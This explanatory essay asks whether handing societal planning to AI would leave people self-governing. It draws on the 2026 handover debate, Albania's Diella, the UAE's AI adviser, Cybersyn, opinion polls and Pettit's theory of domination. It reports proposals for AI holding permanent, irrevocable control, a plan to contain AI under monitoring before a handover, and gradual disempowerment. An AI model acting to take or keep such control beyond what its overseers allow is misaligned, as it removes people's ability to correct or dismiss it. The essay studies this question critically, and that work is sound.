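# Would Letting AI Plan Everything Keep Humans Self-Governing?

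## What would it mean to let AI plan everything, and who proposes it?

Governments decide how many homes a city should have, which power stations to close and how much of the health budget goes to hospitals, then direct officials and firms to act on those decisions. Some AI researchers and writers propose that people should one day instruct AI systems to do this planning for a whole society. An AI planner is one or more AI systems that choose a society's goals, or the means to goals people set, and direct how others carry them out. Its mandate is the instruction that authorises it and defines what it may decide.

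Whether people would still govern themselves under this proposal is a separate question from whether AI would plan well. A people governs itself when it makes the decisions that bind it. If the people give an AI planner one mandate and it makes every later decision, they may be governing themselves through a very capable civil service, or they may have appointed a ruler. The answer depends largely on what the mandate says and whether the people can revoke it.

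### Planning and carrying out a plan

Planning has two parts, choosing goals and choosing means. A city council that resolves to shorten the wait for social housing has chosen a goal. When it decides to build 5,000 flats near railway stations rather than subsidise private rents, it has chosen a means. Architects, bricklayers and clerks then carry out the plan.

AI can come in at any of these points. Software that pays pensions by a formula parliament wrote is carrying out a plan and makes almost no choices. An AI system that picks the formula is planning, even if human clerks make every payment. The line between planning and carrying out a plan is not sharp, because whoever carries out a plan makes small choices that it left open, and enough of these add up to a policy. The line between goals and means is even less clear, at least when the goal is vague.

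Suppose a country of ten million people keeps its parliament, courts and elections but instructs an AI planner to run housing, energy, health and the budget so as to "raise well-being fairly, within the constitution". The people have formally chosen the goal, but the AI planner has to interpret it before it can choose how to achieve it. For example, the last 100 million in the budget could pay for either a new drug for 2,000 cancer patients, most of them over seventy, or insulation for 10,000 damp flats where children have asthma. Either would raise well-being, and the constitution permits both, but citizens disagree about what "fairly" means. Some think it means helping whoever is worst off, and others think it means helping as many people as possible. With four policy areas drawing on one budget, the AI planner would have to make such judgments thousands of times a year.

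### Five degrees of delegation

How much control the ten million people have given up depends on who has the final say and for how long. The five degrees of delegation below cover the range. All five use the same example, deciding where to build 40,000 new homes, to make the differences easier to see.

1. AI advises. The AI planner forecasts rents, commuting times and flood risk for any site that ministers ask about. Ministers write the plan, and may ignore the forecasts.
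2. AI proposes and people choose. The AI planner draws up three complete plans. Parliament picks one, amends it, or sends all three back.
3. AI decides and people can veto. The AI planner publishes a plan that takes effect after sixty days unless parliament votes it down.
4. AI decides under a general mandate people can withdraw. The AI planner picks the sites, buys the land and signs the contracts, and nobody votes on any particular plan. Parliament or a referendum can end the mandate and take planning back.
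5. AI decides for good. The AI planner does all the same things, and no vote or procedure exists that would remove it, or none that would work.

Choosing and vetoing differ in what happens when parliament does nothing. No homes are built if parliament has to choose and fails to, but all of them are built if it can only veto and doesn't. A busy or divided parliament will therefore have very different amounts of influence under the two arrangements, though its members may be equally clever and well informed in both.

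Whether people can withdraw a mandate is harder to observe. A country where they can and one where they cannot might build the same homes in the same places for twenty years, so a visitor could not tell them apart.

A country can also apply different degrees to different decisions. It might let an AI planner balance the electricity grid under a general mandate, because no human could react fast enough, but only let it advise on which hospitals to close. The degree written into law may also differ from the one in practice. If a parliament has the legal power to choose but always passes the AI planner's first proposal unread, the planner is in practice making the decision.

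### Domination, collective self-rule and delegation

Domination is the central idea of republican theory, a tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) that goes back to ancient Rome and that the philosopher Philip Pettit did much to revive in the 1990s. Someone dominates you when they have the power to interfere in your choices and you do not control that power, whether or not they use it. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him go where he likes, but may change his mind tomorrow. Republicans say the slave is unfree all along, because they define freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody holds uncontrolled power over you. People who define freedom as the absence of interference have trouble saying what is wrong in this case, since nobody is interfering. A tax office interferes with everybody, but republicans do not count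 its power as domination if citizens really do control it through law, courts and elections.

Collective self-rule means that a people makes the decisions that bind it, as equals, either directly or through agents it controls. Those agents can be parliaments or ministries, and perhaps AI systems. A country where a thousand shareholders write the AI planner's mandate for the other ten million does not rule itself, because its people do not decide as equals. A people can also get what it wants without ruling itself. If a colonial governor builds exactly the railway that the colony's inhabitants would have voted for, the governor has still done it for them. The inhabitants lack authorship, the relation in which an outcome counts as a people's own decision. Self-rule also does not guarantee non-domination for everyone, because a majority can rule itself while dominating a minority.

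In delegation, a principal hands a task to an agent, who carries it out. The agent's discretion is the range of choices that the mandate leaves to the agent. Principals usually delegate because the agent knows more or has more time, which also makes it hard for them to tell whether the agent is doing the job properly. Principals can still control an agent in a few ways. Oversight is watching and judging what the AI planner does, with the power to correct it. Contestability is the power of those affected to challenge a decision before an independent body that can change it. Revocability is the power to withdraw the mandate and resume planning without intolerable harm or disruption. This last condition matters because a right to withdraw is worth little if using it would do too much harm, as it would for a patient who dismissed the surgeon halfway through an operation.

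### The 2026 debate over handover

People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep powerful AI from causing catastrophes, have mostly worried about AI systems seizing control. In 2026 they argued publicly about handover, which means deliberately putting aligned AI systems in control of society's direction in the belief that this serves human interests. Aligned systems are ones that reliably pursue the aims people intend.

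In his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, drew the distinction that organises the debate. According to the investor Michael Parekh's summary in *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026), Alexander separates two views that critics conflate. Successionism holds that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

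Successionists do exist. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that describes humanity as a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. But Alexander distinguishes successionists from handoverists by whose good they want AI rule to serve, and both could end up endorsing the same arrangement of power. That arrangement matters at least as much to self-government as the motive behind it.

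Alexander then imagines five versions of AI rule, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Parekh gives only the names of the first four, so placing them on the five degrees of delegation is partly guesswork.

- Kemalist AI recalls the Turkish army, which for decades saw itself as guardian of Kemal Atatürk's principles and removed elected governments that strayed from them. An AI in that role would presumably leave ordinary politics to people and step in when they threatened the constitutional order. This turns the veto round, so that people decide and the AI can stop them. On the matters it guards, the AI decides for good, since it could hardly do the job if the politicians it was guarding against could dismiss it. (If Alexander had in mind Atatürk's own one-party rule, the comparison would be with a much broader mandate.)
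- President Claude borrows the name of the AI company Anthropic's model. Presidents hold office under a constitution and for a term, so the nearest degree is a general mandate people can withdraw, provided voters really can remove the incumbent.
- Parliament of Angels suggests many AI systems deliberating in place of one. Their number does not fix the degree. If citizens can dismiss the parliament, it works under a mandate they can withdraw, and otherwise it decides for good.
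- Night Watchman is the philosophers' name for a state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else. Such an AI might well decide for good, but over a small territory. It would not be planning anybody's housing.
- God is the version Teslo quotes, and the one she thinks Alexander favours. Once people have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, he would tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This is a mandate with no goal in it, so the AI chooses the goals as well as the means. It belongs with AI deciding for good. People could ask for control back, but an AI with that instruction would return it only if it saw fit.

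The degrees measure who has the last word, not how many subjects it covers. A night watchman nobody can remove and a president who runs everything until the next election are both powerful, but it is hard to say which is more so.

The most detailed proposal covers a narrow field but would control it very tightly. On 9 July 2026 Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The group had become famous in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended badly. When it announced its new scenario, *AI 2040*, the group called its "Plan A" a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act decisively.

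*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how the plan would work. Alexander contributed some of the plan's writing but is not a co-author, and the opinions in his account are his own. Under the plan, the United States and China first agree to move nearly all advanced chips into data centres that each side can audit. They raise the permitted level of AI together, then pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. Guards, monitoring and other AI systems contain these models while the models work on alignment for roughly a decade. Meanwhile, AI forecasters advise voters and politicians on which policies would succeed.

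Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI systems are aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". The American president or the leader of China still makes day-to-day decisions, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. In the country of ten million, elected politicians would still run housing, energy, health and the budget, which the example gives to an AI planner. They would lose the final say over force. That loss seems permanent, because the purpose is to stop humans from misusing these powers, and this wouldn't work if the same humans could take them back whenever they liked.

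In some of the plan's later steps, it is less clear how much humans decide. Before the handover, people have to settle how far the AI systems should obey governments, follow humanity's general will or look for moral truths on their own. Alexander expects that countries will probably either build in their own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals, and that the AI systems will then resolve conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining" among themselves. Later, superintelligent systems help chart humanity's future "in consultation with human governments". A government can be consulted and then overruled, so that phrase could describe quite different degrees of delegation.

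Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the scenario, describe the decade before superintelligence as a time for "keeping the whole thing reversible". That description covers only the years before the handover.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would hand over more than the missiles. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that it is very important to give most high-stakes decisions to AI once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. It recommends systems whose values change as they reflect on them. Citizens who gave such a system a mandate would know its starting values but not the ones it would act on thirty years later, so the proposal delegates the choice of goals.

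Teslo objects to handover even if everything goes right. She says it would make people the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. A referendum on handover would answer only her objection about consent. She also doubts that anyone could be sure enough of an AI's benevolence to act on it.

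According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. The estimate is an impression, based on conversations rather than a survey. Teslo had those conversations in San Francisco, where she had moved three weeks before she published the essay. The figure also combines people who would welcome a benevolent AI ruler with people who are resigned to one. Her essay opens with a lab employee of the resigned kind, who told her that AI rule was not his preferred outcome but that he saw no other option after superintelligence, and that he feared everyone's death more.

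Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will displace humans as the force directing society. In a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said he "despises" the consensus. He thinks its adherents have already been too hasty, since they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is if they had been told five or ten years ago what current AI systems can do. But he concedes that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human competitors, society may have to abandon many basic tenets of liberalism. Ball (2026), in *The Silent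 Consensus*, published a version of the lecture in November as his personal view and not OpenAI's. Like Teslo's, his claim about what the industry believes is an insider's report, not a survey. But if he is even roughly right, it would be a mistake to read her 30 to 40 percent as the share of researchers who want AI to rule.

If AI rule is inevitable, it could also arrive without a mandate. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies step by step, without any AI system seizing power or anyone deciding to give it up. They argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and consumers. As AI does more of the work, that need weakens, and institutions that keep humans involved lose out to those that do not. Handover differs because people choose it. The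 two can still mix. A country could adopt the rule that AI proposes and people choose, and competitive pressure could then reduce the choosing to a formality without any change in the law.

Many prominent people in the field reject handover, including some whose companies are building the systems. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), collects their statements. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, disavows the silent consensus. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control with the help of AI monitoring. He says this would require a cap on the pace of progress, but Mowshowitz notes that he has no good way to set one. OpenAI also opposes handover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected it after Axios reported in late November that people inside his company commonly favoured surrendering some decisions to superintelligent AI. Connor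 Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks the denial is hard to reconcile with Amodei's own writing and with more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with everything Amodei has said in public.

Mowshowitz finds no worked-out alternative to handover, from Amodei or anyone else. He writes that most company leaders know people do not want handover, and that they talk about doing something democratic in the hope that wiser AI systems will help fill in the details. The only way he knows to avoid handover without ending up with something at least as bad is not to build superintelligence.

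## What have governments handed to AI so far, and does the public want more?

Governments have used software to help decide individual cases for decades, sometimes with terrible results, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme. Those systems mostly carried out policies that officials had already set. Giving AI a role in setting policy is newer and much rarer. Albania and the United Arab Emirates have made the best-known attempts, and both have kept the final say with people, at least formally. Chile tried something related in the early 1970s with a mainframe computer and a telex network.

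### Albania's virtual minister

Diella, whose name means "sun" in Albanian, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for the Information Society, the state's IT agency, developed it with Microsoft. That September Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a seat in his cabinet and put it in charge of public procurement, promising tenders "100 percent free from corruption", as Tirana Times (2025) reported. (A tender is the competition in which firms bid for a public contract.)

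The presidential decree that made Rama prime minister was more modest than the announcement. It gave him responsibility for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, Diella, according to Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). That wording gives the software no power, and Rama has to answer for any bad decision it makes.

McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a law firm's analysis, lists four tasks planned for Diella in procurement: helping to draft the terms of reference, specifying which firms are eligible, setting price limits, and checking that bidders' documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert reviews Diella's recommendation at each stage before it becomes official, and the system keeps an audit trail. Of the five degrees of delegation, this is the one in which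 AI proposes and people choose.

The four tasks can decide who wins a contract, even though they sound clerical. Suppose the health ministry wants 50 ambulances. If the eligibility rules require a bidder to have delivered 200 ambulances in the past three years, perhaps only one firm in the country qualifies, so the rule has picked the winner before any bids are opened. An expert who reviews the draft rule in isolation might find it sensible. Requiring the reviewer's signature therefore keeps the choice under human control only if the reviewer has the time and knowledge to see what effect the rule would have.

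Very little of this seems to be running yet. On 17 November 2026, fourteen months after Diella's appointment, the public broadcaster's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (Kalemi, 2026) reported that "Minister Diella" was presenting a new model of centralised procurement. Rama was more cautious in his speech on the model, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, saying that the government was now ready to start building the new electronic procurement system. Diella would give each firm a virtual file that drew on more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer had to collect certificates from separate offices. It would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids, and was "being prepared" for the work. *Prokurimet publike me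 asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella soon.

In its summary of the speech, the government also promises that humans will keep making the decisions. Diella could still supervise the process if supervising means flagging problems for officials to resolve. But human control is harder to reconcile with the original promise of incorruptible tenders, because an official who can overrule the software could take a bribe to do so. An independent reviewer might catch this by reading the audit trail.

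Rama also said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31 percent of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. These are the government's own figures, but if they are right, most of the improvement came from ordinary legal and administrative reform, since Diella was still being prepared.

Besmir Semanaj, who has worked in information technology for 17 years, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system", and that nobody outside knew what data it relied on or who maintained it. For now, Diella is best described as AI that advises, mostly on citizens' paperwork. The chatbot, the decree and the cabinet title are documented, but its role in tenders has only been announced.

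Critics worry more about who controls Diella than about how capable it is. The opposition appealed to the Constitutional Court over who would be accountable for Diella's decisions, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) objected that Rama had created the post without a constitutional basis or public debate, and that no independent watchdog could scrutinise how the system worked.

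A criminal investigation into the agency that built Diella has made that objection more pressing. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director but had indicted nobody by August, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. The case still shows the weak point in the argument for an incorruptible minister, because the people who write the software's rules and choose its data might take bribes even though the software has no use for them.

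Albania has also promised an AI assistant to each of the 83 members of parliament from Rama's Socialist Party. According to McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants are supposed to transcribe sessions, brief members on debates they missed and suggest responses, and the government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. The assistants would only advise, but parliament is supposed to hold the government to account, and the government would be supplying the tool that suggests how its own party's members respond in debates.

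### The United Arab Emirates' AI adviser

The Emirati programme is broader and closer to planning. In April 2025 the cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. The government described a system that would link federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, track how laws affect people and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. It expected lawmaking to become up to 70 percent faster. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies from January 2026. It would analyse decisions as ministers and directors discussed them.

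The AI is an advisory member of the cabinet and has no vote. It does slightly more in lawmaking, where it proposes text and officials decide what to do with it. Ministers can ignore it in either role, and the country's rulers can switch it off. The office and the cabinet seat are documented, but the 70 percent figure was a forecast. The announcements gave outsiders no way to find out how often ministers follow the system's advice or what happens when they don't.

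This case also shows that a low degree of delegation protects collective self-rule only where people already have some. The five degrees measure only how much the principal has given up to the AI, and in the Emirates the principal is not the people. The country is a federation of seven monarchies. Its Federal National Council, half of whose members the rulers appoint, can discuss federal laws and recommend changes but cannot block them. If the cabinet dismissed its AI adviser, Emiratis would govern themselves no more than they do today.

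### Project Cybersyn in Chile, 1971–73

The idea of running an economy with a computer is much older than modern AI. After his election in 1970, the socialist president Salvador Allende nationalised a large part of Chilean industry, which left the state development agency with many factories to manage. Fernando Flores, a young engineer there, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British consultant who studied how organisations regulate themselves. From 1971 Beer and a Chilean team built Cybersyn, a computer system to help manage the nationalised factories.

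Engineers drew a flow diagram of each factory and picked a few measures of its performance, such as stocks of raw material, output and absenteeism. The factory sent these figures by telex to Santiago, where a statistical program compared them with their normal range and looked for signs of a trend. If it found a problem, the factory's managers got the first alert and had a set time to fix it. The alert went to the next level of the administration only if they failed. The team also built a futuristic operations room with seven chairs, where officials could view data on the economy on wall screens, but it never got beyond a prototype.

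Cybersyn therefore only gave advice, mostly about where to look, which is less than today's headlines about it sometimes suggest. People set the production targets, chose the indicators and decided how to respond to alerts.

People argued then, and still do, about whom the system served. Allende wanted a decentralising system that workers helped run. Beer liked to recall explaining his model of an organisation to the president, level by level. He was about to say that the top box stood for Allende when the president said "at last, the people". To protect the factories' autonomy, Beer had alerts go up only after a delay. But early in 1973, some critics in the British press described a country controlled by a computer.

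*Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, by the historian Eden Medina (2011), gives the critics some support. Medina found no computer giving orders, but workers had little part in the design. Beer had hoped that they would help to model their own factories. The engineers mostly talked to managers instead, so technical experts decided which facts about a factory counted.

Cybersyn's greatest success was also fairly centralised. In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government and blocked much of the country's transport. Officials used the telex network to find out where food and fuel were short and which roads were open, and directed the few hundred trucks they still had accordingly. This arguably served workers, many of whom supported Allende and kept their factories open, but it did so by sending information to the centre and orders back out. The same machines could support centralised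 or decentralised government, depending largely on the rules about who saw an alert first. The military coup of September 1973 ended Cybersyn before it was clear which would prevail.

### What people say about AI rule

None of these governments asked its citizens in a referendum whether they wanted AI in the job. Polls are the best substitute, and the most direct one on handover comes from the American firm Blue Rose Research. It described the futures that AI companies present as success to slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, published the main results in late November:

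- 68 percent want humans to make all major decisions.
- 67 percent view an AI-run future negatively.
- 59 percent reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 65 percent oppose a world without work, while 20 percent welcome it and 15 percent are unsure.
- 58 percent would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

Teslo, who opposes handover herself, stresses that most respondents were rejecting hopeful scenarios, in which nobody dies and the AI does what its makers intended. This makes the poll more informative about self-government than the many surveys that ask whether AI is dangerous, since someone who fears extinction might still accept a safe AI ruler.

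The wording matters a great deal, though. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), an essay in the form of an interview with a chatbot, reports that two thirds of respondents rejected a carefree life in which AI does nearly all the work and makes nearly all the decisions. This is probably the same result as the 67 percent in Teslo's list. The question compared the people living that life to well-cared-for "pet dogs", so some respondents may have been objecting to the comparison. A pollster could test this by giving half the sample the same question without the comparison.

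The same poll included a less colourful question, which Koenfucius describes as being about a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm. Six in ten rejected that too, so the comparison with dogs may have added some points to the result, but it is very unlikely to have produced the majority.

The stop-button result is less robust. In September 2026, two months before Teslo's article, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Both results can be true of the same public, because a button offers only two options and someone who wants AI to slow down has to pick the nearer one. If "slow down" were a third option, the majority for stopping might disappear.

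Small changes to a question about trust also affect the answers. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adult citizens in the spring how much they trusted AI to make "ethical decisions", and 23 percent said a great deal or a fair amount, while 64 percent said not much or not at all. For "unbiased decisions", the trusting share was higher, at 32 percent. Some people evidently think AI might be impartial without being good, which would be worrying in a ruler.

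The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found similar scepticism about generative AI, which writes text and makes images. Only 22.3 percent of Americans thought such systems could make the right decisions without human supervision, and 28.9 percent thought they could operate in the public's best interest. But 41.5 percent at least somewhat agreed that these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". People who picture a tool of that kind are answering a different question from those who picture a superintelligence, even when the poll's wording is the same.

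Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 percent of 1,509 American adults were concerned in the summer of 2025 about "AI dominating humans". That total includes 28 percent who were only somewhat concerned, the largest group, and about 41 percent who were very or extremely concerned. The question did not define domination. Most respondents probably imagined machines ordering people about, but a republican political theorist would also count a kindly machine that nobody could control.

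Americans agree more about placing checks on AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards for these companies, while 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. A voter worried about misuse might oppose a handover to AI without having any view about what the AI itself would want.

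All these figures are American. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the survey literature, notes that attitudes can vary a lot between cultures and regions, so the Blue Rose numbers can't be taken to represent opinion worldwide.

### Why distrust of politicians is not consent

AI does much better in polls when the alternative is a politician. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries whether they would replace some of their members of parliament with an algorithm that had access to their data. Fifty-one percent of the Europeans were in favour. Support within Europe was highest in Spain, at 66 percent, while 69 percent of the British were against. Support in China was about 75 percent. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs the international Global Dialogues surveys, found that respondents tended to trust AI chatbots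 more than their elected representatives. They trusted the companies that make the chatbots less than the chatbots themselves. Each round covers roughly a thousand people across dozens of countries, so the results reflect a broad mix of people but show very little about any one country.

Such results only rank AI against politicians, so they don't show that people want AI to rule. Many voters would say that the governor of the central bank is more competent than the finance minister, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to let the governor set their taxes. Someone who ranks AI above politicians could want any of the five degrees of delegation. They might want an AI adviser so that voters could catch politicians out.

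An older experiment, reported by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), separated these possibilities by giving 572 people different accounts of how the EU might divide its budget. In one version elected politicians decided, as they do now, in another an AI system decided alone, and in a third both had a part. Respondents then judged three kinds of legitimacy: whether citizens had a say, whether the process was sound, and whether the results were good.

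Respondents rated the existing arrangement best for giving citizens a say. On process and results, they saw no difference between politicians deciding alone and politicians deciding with AI, but they tended to find it illegitimate for AI to decide alone. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and people who use AI every day may have become more relaxed about it. However, there is no sign in the Blue Rose results that most Americans now accept AI deciding alone.

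Distrust of politicians is also an odd reason to want AI rule, since politicians would probably write the AI's mandate. An Albanian who suspects that ministers rig tenders has some reason to suspect the software those ministers commission, too. The distrust would support handing power to AI only if somebody other than the politicians controlled it, and people asked to choose between an algorithm and a member of parliament are not told who that would be.

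The questions in these polls were not specific enough to establish consent to an AI planner. In one poll, 68 percent of Americans wanted humans to make all major decisions, but respondents had to judge for themselves which decisions were major. In the country of ten million, some citizens would consider where to build 40,000 new homes a major decision, while others would happily leave it to the AI planner as long as parliament set the budget. Their answers might change if they learned that the mandate ran for four years, or that nobody could end it.

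## Can people be unfree under a planner that treats them well?

Polls can show whether people want an AI planner, but not whether they would be free under one. To separate that question from worries about safety, suppose the AI planner in the country of ten million is certain to be benevolent. It never lies, never punishes its critics and always tries to do what is best for the people. It also has the final say, and nobody can dismiss it or change its instructions. Republicans think the people in this country are unfree. Critics of republicanism think the people may be perfectly free, or that whatever is wrong with their situation has little to do with freedom.

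### The kindly master and the doorkeeper

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) compares three theories of what makes a choice free to arrive at the example of the kindly slave master. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle makes you unfree only if it blocks the option you want. The liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin pointed out that, if Hobbes were right, a prisoner who longed to escape could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin compared options to doors and concluded that, for a choice to be free, all of them must be open, including those you don't want to go through.

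Pettit agrees with Berlin but adds a doorkeeper. Every door is open, but the doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, so you can walk through whichever you like only because the doorkeeper lets you. The kindly master has the same power over the slave's whole life. Pettit's modern examples include a husband with legal powers his wife lacks and an employer who can fire people at will. The husband and the employer may be kind, and may even wish they didn't have this power, but the wife and the employee still depend on them staying kind.

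Berlin's prisoner has a parallel in the slave who flatters his master. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave could free himself by flattering his master until the master no longer wanted to interfere. Pettit denies that you can become free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet" (quoted in Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, 2017). A defender of Berlin can reply that flattery, unlike learning to like prison, does give a person more options. That is true, but the slave has to keep flattering his master to keep those options.

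Domination is uncontrolled power to interfere in someone's choices. For Pettit, interfering means removing an option, penalising it or misleading the person about it. He is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, the choices a society should protect equally for everyone, such as speech, movement, work and ownership. An AI planner that could only choose the colour of buses would hardly dominate anybody, but it would have power over a basic liberty if it could force a farmer to sell the field beside a railway station to make room for 400 homes.

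On Pettit's account, a planner's benevolence does not make people free, because the check on its power must come from outside it. He writes, in a passage Simpson also quotes, "Freedom requires independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others". He allows an exception for an inner check that disables the agent, as a phobia does. Whether training could do this to an AI system depends partly on what kind of agent it is. But even an AI planner incapable of malice would face choices that benevolence does not settle, such as whether to spend the last 100 million on the cancer drug or on insulating the damp flats, and the people would get whichever it thought fairer.

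### How a state can have power without dominating

Republicans accept that a state can tax and police people without dominating them, as long as those people control the state. In *On the People's Terms*, his 2012 book on democracy, Pettit argues that the people must share this control equally.

In his example of interference that leaves you in control, you give a friend the key to your alcohol cabinet and make her promise to return it only 24 hours after you ask. When she refuses to hand it over tonight, she interferes with your choice, but on your terms. If she kept the key because she had decided that you drink too much, she would be dominating you, even if she was right.

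In a state of ten million people, citizens must share control of the state, because any one citizen with sole control would dominate the rest. In *Democratic control*, a chapter of the same book, Pettit (2013) therefore sets three conditions for people's influence over their government.

- It must be individualized, so that each citizen has an equal share. A mandate that only a thousand shareholders wrote would fail here.
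- It must be unconditioned, so that it does not depend on the ruler's goodwill or anyone else's. An AI planner that consulted everybody because it was considerate could stop consulting them. For Pettit, what secures people's influence is their readiness to resist an unresponsive government, through protest, civil disobedience and ultimately revolution.
- It must be efficacious, so that it pushes the government in a direction people find acceptable. A referendum that the AI planner read and then ignored would not count.

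The usual way to meet these conditions is through elections, legal limits on officials, and ways for citizens to challenge them. But Simpson points out that Pettit's account does not strictly require elections. Suppose software could work out people's political preferences from their web searches and posts as accurately as a vote does, and a fair process turned those preferences into policy. If the public was ready to force the government to comply, all three conditions would hold. So Pettit's theory allows an AI planner if the people can make it do what they want.

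The benevolent AI planner in the example fails the second condition because people can influence it only as far as it allows. On Pettit's view, it therefore dominates them. A planner that made much worse plans would not dominate them if they could steer it.

Ordinary constitutional limits would not be enough to make people free under an AI planner. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) distinguishes three powers through which a state can dominate: corralling power to keep people inside its borders, discriminatory power to single people out, and discretionary power to choose whatever uniform laws it likes. A constitution could open the borders and make the AI planner treat like cases alike, but the planner would still decide alone which laws everybody had to live under.

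Pettit offers two tests for whether people have enough protection. One of them, the eyeball test, covers relations between people. You pass if you can look others in the eye without having good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere with you. The test depends on whether you have such a reason, not on how you feel, so a timid person with secure rights passes and a defiant slave fails.

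The tough-luck test applies to the state. Suppose the government decides to build a prison behind your house. If you and your neighbours share equally in controlling how it makes such decisions, you have reason to think you were just unlucky. If you don't share that control, you may reasonably suspect that the authorities are hostile or indifferent to people like you.

The benevolent AI planner seems to pass both of Pettit's tests. The farmer who loses her field knows that the planner bears her no ill will, so she can put the loss down to bad luck and has no reason to fear the planner. Pettit could answer that her confidence rests on the planner's character, while his tests are meant to show whether people have enough control over those in power. That seems right as a reading of Pettit, but it means that the tests are reliable only where nobody can be certain of the ruler's character. Nobody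 has ever been able to be certain of a human ruler's character, so this problem could easily go unnoticed.

### Lovett's reliable rules

Republican theorists disagree about what counts as control. Lovett and Pettit note in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that some require the affected person to exercise it, directly or indirectly, while others think well-designed legal constraints can be enough. Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) sets out a theory of the second kind. In this theory, power is arbitrary to the extent that no effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned constrain it from outside. Arbitrary power also dominates people more severely the more they depend on the relationship, and they depend on it more when leaving is harder.

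Whether the benevolent AI planner dominates people then depends on its rules. An instruction to "raise well-being fairly, within the constitution" rules out very little, so the planner's power under it is largely arbitrary. But suppose the mandate let the planner take land only within a kilometre of a station and only at 120 percent of the market price, and a court could stop it from doing anything else. The farmer would then know when her land could be taken and how the price would be set, and she would be much less dominated even though she had never voted on the rule. She would still be more dependent than a young nurse who could find work abroad next month, because the farmer's living is tied to her field.

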